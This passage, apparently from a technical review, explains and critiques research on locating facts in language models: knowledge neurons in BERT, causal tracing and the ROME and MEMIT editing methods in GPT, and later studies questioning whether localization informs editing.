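The reported running time suggests that the actual computation was less exact. For each fact, scoring 36,864 neurons separately, with 20 steps and nine prompts, would take about 6.6 million runs, but the whole procedure took 13.3 seconds. The researchers probably scaled many neurons together, in which case a neuron's score only approximates the effect of ablating it alone.

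### Suppressing and amplifying

For comparison, Dai and colleagues applied the same thresholds and filter to the neurons with the highest activations. The changes in the table are relative, so a fall of 29% would lower a probability from 50% to about 35.5%.

| | Knowledge neurons | Most active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
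| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The drop in the answer's probability after suppression is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure chose neurons whose removal should cause such a drop. It mainly confirms that the approximation works and that removing the neurons together still has an effect. Doubling the activations is a more independent test, since the score used to choose the neurons covers only activations between zero and the normal value.

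The baseline is also easy to beat. Two unrelated facts share about half of their most active neurons, so many of these neurons probably have little to do with either fact. Using the neurons chosen for a different fact as the baseline would have been stricter and shown whether the effect is specific to the fact.

A separate test on sentences from the web gives some evidence that knowledge neurons are specific to particular facts. Their average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both parts of a fact (with the answer masked), and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first part. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences that called Dublin the capital, and much less active on one that called it an iconic destination. This is again a correlation, but the sentences were not used to choose the neurons.

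### Updating a fact and erasing a relation

In two small case studies, Dai and colleagues changed BERT's weights. To update a fact, they took its knowledge neurons, dropped any that at least 10% of the facts with the same relation shared, and edited the remaining values:

v_new = v − t + 8t′

Here t and t′ are the word embeddings of the old and new answers. They tried this on ten facts per relation. BERT stopped giving the old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the new one in 34.4%. When they edited the same number of random neurons instead, the rates were 4.7% and 0.0%.

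The edit adds a large multiple of the new answer's embedding to the neuron's output weights, which should favour that answer whenever the neuron is active. Its success shows that the neurons are active on the right prompts, but it could succeed even if their original output weights did not encode the old answer. Editing random neurons may have failed simply because those neurons were inactive.

The researchers tried to erase a relation by setting to zero the values of the 20 knowledge neurons that appeared most often across its facts. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the typical probability of the right answer, so higher is worse. The edit for places of work raised perplexity on that relation from 58 to 140, and on other relations by 10.1%. The edit for citizenship raised it from 28.0 to 38.3, and on other relations by 4.2%. The typical probability of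 the right citizenship fell from about 3.6% to 2.6%, so the relation was weaker but still present. Perplexity for birthplaces and occupations more than doubled, but it had been above 1,400 before the edit, so BERT had little knowledge of these relations to erase.

### Influence without storage

A neuron can change an answer without storing the fact. For example, a neuron might become active whenever a prompt asks for a capital and raise the scores of all capital cities. Suppressing it would make "Dublin" less likely after the Ireland prompt, even though the neuron doesn't connect Dublin with Ireland. Facts with the same relation shared, on average, 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons, so some knowledge neurons may work this way.

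Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so the neurons may only strengthen an answer that attention heads have already brought there from the word "Ireland" by the upper layers. This would also explain why most of the neurons are near the top. Meng and colleagues later examined the other positions too, in their causal tracing experiments.

Swapping activations between prompts can separate these cases better than suppressing neurons can. If a few neurons encode the capital, copying their activations from a prompt about France into one about Ireland should change the answer from "Dublin" to "Paris". In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tried this in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of five pairs of countries. The answer did not change for any pair.

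Balogh also scored the neurons in that layer for 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, which would be unexpected if they stored particular facts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer for 17 prompts, and the average change across all 20 prompts was an increase of 8.0 percentage points. Balogh concluded that these neurons direct the model towards or away from common function words, and that using integrated gradients to locate facts confuses influence with storage.

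The rise is puzzling because a positive score should mean that removing the neuron lowers the probability. The ranking may have ignored the sign of the score, or the neurons may behave differently when removed together. Balogh tested one layer of one model and did not establish whether the conclusion applies to BERT. The overlap figures suggest that BERT differs, since facts with different relations shared almost no neurons there. Still, the paraphrase filter would not remove a neuron that influences every prompt, because such a neuron passes the threshold for every wording.

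### The same fact in other words

The filter rests on the assumption that a fact uses the same neurons however someone phrases the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Knowledge Localization* with GPT-2 and two larger models, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They found the neurons for each wording separately and calculated a consistency score:

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

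This measure is lenient, since two wordings sharing a neuron are enough for it to count as consistent. They classed a fact as inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. With Dai and colleagues' attribution method, 44% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in LLaMA2-7b and 84% in LLaMA3-8b. The remaining facts averaged only 0.16 to 0.21.

Some of this inconsistency could come from the attribution method. Two other methods gave similar results, and all three classified 77% of LLaMA3-8b's facts as inconsistent. But the other two methods refine integrated gradients and could share its faults.

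The researchers therefore also intervened, trying to erase facts by setting to zero the weights of the neurons found for one wording. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the erasure score was 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on the others, where higher means more successful. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score on other wordings of inconsistent facts to 0.40, but also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 105%, compared with 5% when only the neurons for one wording were erased.

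Chen and colleagues concluded that for most facts these neurons are specific to the question rather than to the fact. They also concluded that attention helps select the neurons, because weakening the strongest attention scores lowered the activations of a question's own neurons much more than those of other neurons. The results could also mean that the model stores the fact elsewhere and that the fact reaches the output through different neurons depending on the wording. Chen and colleagues did not test BERT, so their results do not directly refute the findings on it, but they make it unsafe to assume that filtering for shared neurons will find where a larger model stores a fact.

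### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The view that critics call the knowledge neuron thesis, as in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), still has support. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites this line of work as strong evidence that language models store facts in their MLP layers. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes how researchers have extended the method to neurons for particular languages, cultures and biases, following a common template in which they score the neurons, select the highest-scoring ones and intervene on them. It also notes that integrated gradients takes a lot of computation in models with billions of parameters.

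*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses the original attribution method to find neurons linked to a model's knowledge of social bias, then strengthens them to make the model's answers less biased. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) looks for neurons that help or harm performance on a whole task. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, whereas Dai and colleagues could handle only single-word answers.

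In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) extended the idea to a model that describes pictures. They digitally removed an object from a photograph, looked for neurons whose activations changed, and used gradients to narrow the list. When they added noise to the neurons found for a bear on a rock, the model described a large, dark-haired man instead. They also checked captions of other objects, a specificity test missing from the original suppression experiment.

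Recent work is more careful about what the score can establish. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that versions of integrated gradients for internal neurons differ from one another and may lack the mathematical properties that justified the original method. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats gradient scores as local approximations that researchers should check with interventions.

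Other researchers doubt that the neuron is the right unit. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that a model stores more facts than it has neurons, so each neuron must help store several. They used sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. In Gemma-2 models, removing the features most active for a fact lowered the answer's probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing knowledge neurons. The comparison is uneven, because these features came from the whole residual stream and the neurons only from MLP layers. Features from the MLP activations alone had a slightly smaller effect, but still much larger than that of the neurons.

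## Causal tracing and the editing of facts in GPT

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) intervened at every token and every layer while a GPT model recalled a fact, whereas Dai and colleagues had scored BERT's neurons only at the blank the model had to fill. Meng and Bau's team called their method causal tracing. They then rewrote facts by changing the weights of a single MLP layer, and took the success of these edits as evidence that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

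### Three runs on one fact

A GPT model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". After each layer, the model holds one vector for each token, the current value of the residual stream, which Meng and colleagues call a hidden state. Tracing the fact takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves every hidden state.
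2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can still read "is in downtown", but it can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its clean value.

Two differences in the probability P of "Seattle" summarise the result:

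total effect = P(clean run) − P(corrupted run)

indirect effect of a state = P(restoration run) − P(corrupted run)

Averaging the second quantity over many facts gives the average indirect effect of a state at that layer and position, which measures sufficiency rather than necessity.

Meng and colleagues drew ten samples of noise for each prompt from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was three times that of the model's token embeddings. With a third of that standard deviation, the noise hardly lowered the answer's probability, so restoring a state could recover little. Many later experiments replace the subject with another name instead of adding noise.

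### An early site and a late site

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, numbered from 0. Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 facts that the model already completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows the largest average indirect effects.

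| Restored activations | Token | Layer at the peak | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten layers of MLP outputs | Last of the subject | centred on 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten layers of attention outputs | Last of the subject | not given | 1.6 points |
| Ten layers of attention outputs | Last of the prompt | centred on 32 | about 8 points |

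Hidden states had strong effects in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the top layers, which Meng and colleagues call the late site. They did not find this surprising, since the model computes its output from the final state there, so restoring that state reproduces the clean output exactly. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, which they call the early site. In the example, this is the end of "Needle", several words before the model outputs a city. Restoring a single vector there recovered almost half of the total effect.

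At the early site, MLP outputs had about four times the effect of attention outputs. However, restoring the output of a single MLP layer usually did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored ten adjacent layers at once. The 6.6 points are therefore the joint effect of ten layers and do not show that any one of them contains the fact. The 8.7-point effect given for hidden states also conflicts with the appendix, which states that restoring layer 15 raised the answer's average probability to 15.0%, an increase of about 6.5 points.

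The averages hide differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer at the subject's last token separately for each prompt, restoring that state raised the average probability by about 11 points, to 19.5%. For some subjects, an earlier token mattered more than the last one. The state at "Windows" mattered most for recalling who makes Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" mattered more than "Electric" for locating the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric.

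### Cutting the MLP path

A clean state at the last token of "Needle" can influence the answer in two ways. Later attention layers can carry it unchanged to the end of the prompt, or later MLP layers at the same token can first add information to it. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues restored the state but kept that token's MLP outputs at their values from the corrupted run.

Freezing the MLP outputs removed the effect of states in the lowest layers, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such contrast. This suggests that a state in a low layer identifies the subject but depends on later MLP layers to supply the city, whereas a state in a higher layer already contains the information needed for the answer.

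The frozen MLP outputs come from a run with a garbled subject, so they may add misleading information as well as block the MLP route. The comparison with attention reduces this concern, because the frozen attention outputs come from the same garbled run.

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a vector that identifies the subject and add properties of that subject to the residual stream. In their account, these additions accumulate over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token of the prompt. Recall of a fact would therefore happen in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

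Causal tracing changes a model's activations but not its weights, where facts would be stored. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to write new facts into the weights of one MLP layer, using a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

### Deriving the rank-one edit

Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron in an MLP layer as a separate memory. ROME instead treats the matrix W of the neurons' outgoing weights as a single memory for whole vectors. The key *k* is the vector of all the neurons' activations, and the value *v* is the layer's output:

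W k = v

To change the model's answer for the Space Needle's location to "Paris", ROME computes a key for the Space Needle, a value that produces that answer, and a new matrix that maps the key to the value.

To compute the key k\*, Meng and colleagues run the model on short generated texts that end with the subject's name, record the vector of neuron activations at the name's last token, and average these vectors across the texts. They average because the activations also depend on the words before the name. When they used the name alone, the overall score of the edits in a later test fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

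**The value.** They overwrite the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector *z* and adjust *z* by gradient descent, without changing any weights. The quantity they minimise has two parts:

loss(z) = average of −log P(Paris | prompt, output set to z) + change in predictions after "The Space Needle is a"

The first part makes "Paris" more likely, again averaged over different preceding texts. The second penalises vectors that change the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The resulting vector is v\*.

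**The update.** Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory, and the columns of V their values. The new matrix Ŵ should disturb these associations as little as possible while storing the new one exactly:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to the old associations, which means that

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

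The constraint adds a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, to the condition for the new matrix:

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, which nobody knows. Writing C for K Kᵀ gives:

(Ŵ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Substituting this into Ŵk\* = v\* determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The old keys are unknown too, but they now appear only in C, which records how strongly different neurons are active together. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors computed on Wikipedia text. The change to W is one column vector multiplied by one row vector, so it has rank one. An edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds.

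### One association in a small matrix

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the two numbers in its output are scores for Seattle and Paris. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 1), and the key for another Seattle landmark is (1, 0). The matrix

W = [ 1 0 ; 0 0 ]

gives both landmarks the output (1, 0), or Seattle. In ordinary text, the first neuron is active much more than the second, so let C have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The target value is v\* = (0, 1), or Paris.

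Then C⁻¹k\* = (1/9, 1), and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 10/9. The required change in output is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), so Λ = (−0.9, 0.9). The new matrix is:

Ŵ = [ 0.9 −0.9 ; 0.1 0.9 ]

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit | Output if C is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Other Seattle landmark (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Second neuron alone (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.9, 0.9) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

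The Space Needle moves to Paris, while the other landmark stays almost entirely in Seattle. In the last column, the identity matrix replaces C, so the update treats both neurons alike and the other landmark ends up halfway between the two cities. Using C puts most of the change on the second neuron, which is rarely active, so few other associations depend on it. But the output would change a great deal for an input that activates only this neuron.

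### Testing edits on CounterFact

On an existing question-answering benchmark, zsRE, ROME performed about as well as other editing methods. That benchmark checks for side effects with randomly chosen facts, which an edit is unlikely to disturb. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. One moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Each record supports three main tests:

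- **Efficacy** is how often the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the prompt used for the edit.
- **Paraphrase success** applies the same test to other wordings of the prompt.
- **Neighbourhood success** is how often the model still prefers the true answer for related subjects, such as other organisations based in Ankara.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a single low score lowers it sharply. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on 2,000. They edited one fact at a time and compared ROME with two kinds of fine-tuning on a single MLP layer. Plain fine-tuning trained the layer on the new statement, and constrained fine-tuning also limited how much each weight could change.

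| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
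| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Plain fine-tuning, constrained fine-tuning and ROME all taught the model the new statement almost every time. Plain fine-tuning also spread the new answer to related subjects, especially in GPT-J, and constrained fine-tuning often failed when the statement was reworded. ROME largely avoided both problems. Dai and colleagues' method of editing knowledge neurons reached an efficacy of only 28.7% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 22.2% before any edit, although Meng and colleagues tested another group's implementation with default settings.

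These scores compare only two answers, so a model can pass without ranking the new answer first. Meng and colleagues also examined text that the edited models wrote. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as a physician who had invented the first vaccine, but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers judged text from models edited with ROME to be more consistent with the new fact than text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. Some edits changed more than intended. After an edit that changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL sometimes wrote about the game as if it were office software.

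ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so changing both takes two edits.

### The layer sweep and the claim about storage

The comparison with fine-tuning is weak evidence about location, because both the method and the layer differed. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at layer 18 but fine-tuned layer 0 or 1, where fine-tuning had worked best in preliminary tests. To test location separately, they applied ROME at different layers of the model and took the key from different tokens.

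Edits worked best when the key came from the subject's last token. At that token, paraphrase and neighbourhood success both peaked in the middle layers. Edits generalised best to other wordings at layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect found by causal tracing. Edits that used earlier or later tokens did poorly on at least one of the two measures.

Meng and colleagues reported "strong correlations with the causal analysis" and presented the sweep as confirmation that factual associations are stored in the MLP layers found by tracing. They wrote that the evidence suggests an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

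The sweep more directly supports a narrower conclusion, that the middle layers are a good place to write a new association. As with Dai and colleagues' edits to BERT, a successful edit does not show that the old fact was in the same weights. The agreement between tracing and editing also concerns averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues later found that the place tracing identifies is not necessarily the best place to edit, and disputed inferring one from the other.

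Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, near the late site, to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave the new location on the original prompt but still described the tower as a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it placed the tower across from St Peter's Basilica. This fits the idea that middle MLPs recall facts while late attention only helps to produce the next word, but the two edits again differed in method as well as in which weights they changed.

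### From one fact to thousands

ROME enforces each new association exactly, and later edits can damage earlier ones. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor, MEMIT, that writes many facts at once. It replaces the exact constraint with a compromise between old and new associations. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the changes needed in their outputs, the update to one layer is:

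Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the example above, this formula with the same C would move the Space Needle only 10/19 of the way to Paris. It would also move the other Seattle landmark only 1/19 of the way, compared with 1/10 under ROME. In practice, MEMIT scales C with a setting that controls how much weight the old associations receive.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. To choose them, the researchers traced facts in GPT-J with and without the MLP path. The gap between the two was large in the early layers and shrank after layer 8, so they edited layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 makes one sixth of the required change, layer 4 makes one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest.

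After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on paraphrase success and 73.7% on neighbourhood success, for an overall score of 85.8. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, all three measures were close to 50%, about what a model would get by choosing between the old and new answers at random. ROME's performance had begun to decline by 32 edits. MEMIT's overall score on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX was 82.0.

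These results are for facts inserted in a single batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT makes one edit after another to GPT-J, neighbourhood success declines continuously, as with ROME, but the model deteriorates more slowly.

### Other models and architectures

The early site also appeared in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and smaller versions of GPT-2, but all are transformers of similar design. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) repeated the experiments on Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent language model with no attention heads or MLP layers. It corrupted 400 facts by replacing each subject with another and found the same two sites, one in the middle layers at the subject's last token and one in the later layers at the end of the prompt.

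Unlike the MLPs in GPT, no component of Mamba had strong effects only at the early site. ROME could still edit facts through any of three weight matrices in a range of early and middle layers, and it worked best on the matrix that produces each block's output. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the early site arises because models process text from left to right and cannot identify the subject until the end of its name.

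This explanation does not fit newer evidence well. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in models that fill in masked words and can read the text after the subject as well as before it. They found the same early site in the MLP layers, including in LLaDA, which was trained this way from scratch. The effect was weaker and more spread out than in comparable left-to-right models.

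The role of the MLPs varies more across models than the position of the effect does. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 models and found the expected MLP effect in GPT and LLaMA models, but a larger effect from early attention layers in models based on Qwen. Severing the attention path hardly reduced this effect, a contradiction that Choe and colleagues attribute to a weakness in the severing test. Park and Jo studied a larger Qwen model and also saw a contribution from early attention, but still found the main effect in the MLPs.

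Recent work also makes it harder to assign a fact to one layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest sets of layers that had to process a subject before the model could answer. Most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them, and a different set of layers usually worked too.

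## The dispute over whether locating a fact tells where to edit it

Meng and colleagues' case that the middle layers store facts rested on averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should help a researcher choose which layer to edit for each fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no relationship between the tracing results for a layer and how well editing that layer worked.

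### One fact at a time

Hase and colleagues used 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each one, they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and recorded the share of the lost probability that came back. For many facts this tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9 of the model's 28, the range in which ROME and MEMIT edit it successfully. They then edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability P of the new, false answer:

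rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit that raises the probability of the target answer from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible increase. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer would be easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers.

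A regression across all layers gave the same result. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

This result is partly due to ROME working well at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance lies between the last layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to explain. This is much less of a problem for the scores on reworded prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect still raised that figure only to 30.3%.

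GPT-J might also spread each fact over so many layers that any edit touches part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 points. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, the zsRE questions, and a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero.

### Five editing problems

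Causal tracing restores a true answer after noise has corrupted the subject, whereas the usual edit inserts a false answer for an intact subject. Hase and colleagues tried to make the two tasks more alike with four other editing problems. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". It gives the share of variance in rewrite scores explained by the edit layer alone and by the edit layer and tracing effect together.

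| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning of five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 94.7% → 94.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noisy prompt produces | 29.4% → 31.0% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7% → 85.8% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% → 88.0% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
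| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even with noise added to the subject | 42.2% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. It produced the largest gain, 3.2 points with fine-tuning of five layers. Even for fact forcing, a researcher would do better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer. Tracing's failure to help with erasure is more surprising, because knowing where a model stores a fact should help most when the aim is to remove it.

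### An edit where tracing finds nothing

An edit can succeed at a layer with no tracing effect. For example, suppose three MLP layers add to the residual stream, and their total is the score for Seattle minus the score for Paris. Normally, only layer 5 contributes.

| Run | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 (Seattle) |
| Subject noised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
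| Subject noised, layer 5 restored | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Subject noised, layer 10 restored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 5 edited | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 (Paris) |
| Layer 10 edited | +4 | −8 | 0 | −4 (Paris) |

Tracing correctly finds that layer 5 supplies the city and layer 10 does not. Editing layer 10 works anyway, because the edit outweighs what layer 5 has already added. The edit needs only some pattern of activity in layer 10 that distinguishes the Space Needle from other subjects.

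Hase and colleagues propose the same kind of override: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because swapping whole layers badly damages a transformer, which suggests that each layer needs a particular kind of input. ROME is partly protected from this problem because it optimises the new output for the model's final answer.

Hase and colleagues explain their puzzling result mainly by arguing that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing is used to find where activations carry information about a fact, whereas the question for editing is where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. The best place to edit a fact may therefore not be where it is stored, and a poor match between the two does not make the tracing results false. It also does not show that GPT-J stores these facts somewhere else, since tracing works on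 activations and not on weights. They still credit tracing with pointing to the subject's last token.

Their results do show that causal tracing can't be relied on to choose the best layer for editing an individual fact, at least for these methods and for models of up to 6 billion parameters. When averaged over facts, tracing effects and editing success can still follow similar patterns across layers. In LLaDA, one of the two masked diffusion models that Park and Jo studied, their correlation across layers was 0.98. In the other, Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits continued to work in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Park and Jo therefore chose their editing layers by testing edits at different layers.

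Tracing can also give different layers for the same fact, depending on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that three prompts linking the Eiffel Tower with Paris produced peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. An editor who relied on the trace would have to decide which prompt to use.

### Edits at random heads

Hase and colleagues asked whether a stronger localization result predicts a better edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the reverse, whether a successful edit is evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, makes the model's answers more truthful by using probes to pick 16 of these heads and adding a fixed vector to each one's output.

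Wang and Veitch first compared the located heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, applying the same method to each, and the located heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors, so heads that probe badly may do worse only because they receive poor vectors. A fair comparison requires the best possible edit at each location.

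To approximate it, they trained the edit on pairs of true and false answers. With *o* for the outputs of all heads in a layer and W for the matrix that writes them to the residual stream, the edited layer produces:

new residual stream = old residual stream + (a·o) W b

Training adjusts the vectors *a* and *b*. The vector *b* sets the direction of the change and is zero for every head outside the chosen set. The product *a*·*o* sets the strength of the change for each input.

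Editing the 16 located heads this way worked about as well as training an edit across all the heads, but in many cases so did editing 16 random heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were just as effective alone, none of which had high probe accuracy. The located heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than what the model writes.

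The successful edit at the located heads would have looked like excellent evidence for localization if Wang and Veitch had not compared it with edits at random heads. They conclude that a successful edit alone cannot support localization. Their experiment leaves open whether the located heads contribute to truthful answers, because a trained edit can create an influence at a head that normally has none, as in the layer 10 example. It also tested heads chosen by probes, so it is not direct evidence about causal tracing.

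### Grammar, symmetry and synonyms

A method for locating facts should not produce the same kind of evidence when it is applied to something other than facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons to grammar. They looked for neurons in BERT that help it choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one.

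The search led to just two neurons. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", while the singular neuron appeared for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. It did the same to "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but does not require them, so the neuron seems to reflect both the grammatical rule and which words tend to occur together.

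The neurons linked to grammar were about as localized as those linked to facts, and lay in the same top layers. Suppressing the grammar neurons changed probabilities but rarely the model's choice. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which may concern facts or grammar, and that calling these patterns knowledge is an oversimplification.

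They also tested ROME in two other ways. An edit that changes Canada's capital to Rome should also make the model answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital, and an edit should still work when a word in the prompt is replaced with a synonym. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of the original prompts but did much worse on both tests. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

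The failure on synonyms is strong evidence that the edit was tied to particular words. The results on reversed prompts are harder to interpret. The edited model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", but it could do so even if the edit had fully worked, since the edit didn't change Italy's capital. The model also still identified Ottawa as the capital of Canada, which is a clearer failure. However, a model may store the two directions of a fact separately, in which case editing one would leave the other intact whether or not the edit was made in the right place.

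### What else an edit changes

Some other facts ought to change with an edit. If someone edits a model to change Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, its answer about the city where he studied should also change from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing methods scored about 50% on such questions, compared with 90% on simple rewordings. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues called these further changes ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure them. They found that prominent methods often fail to update the related facts to match the edit.

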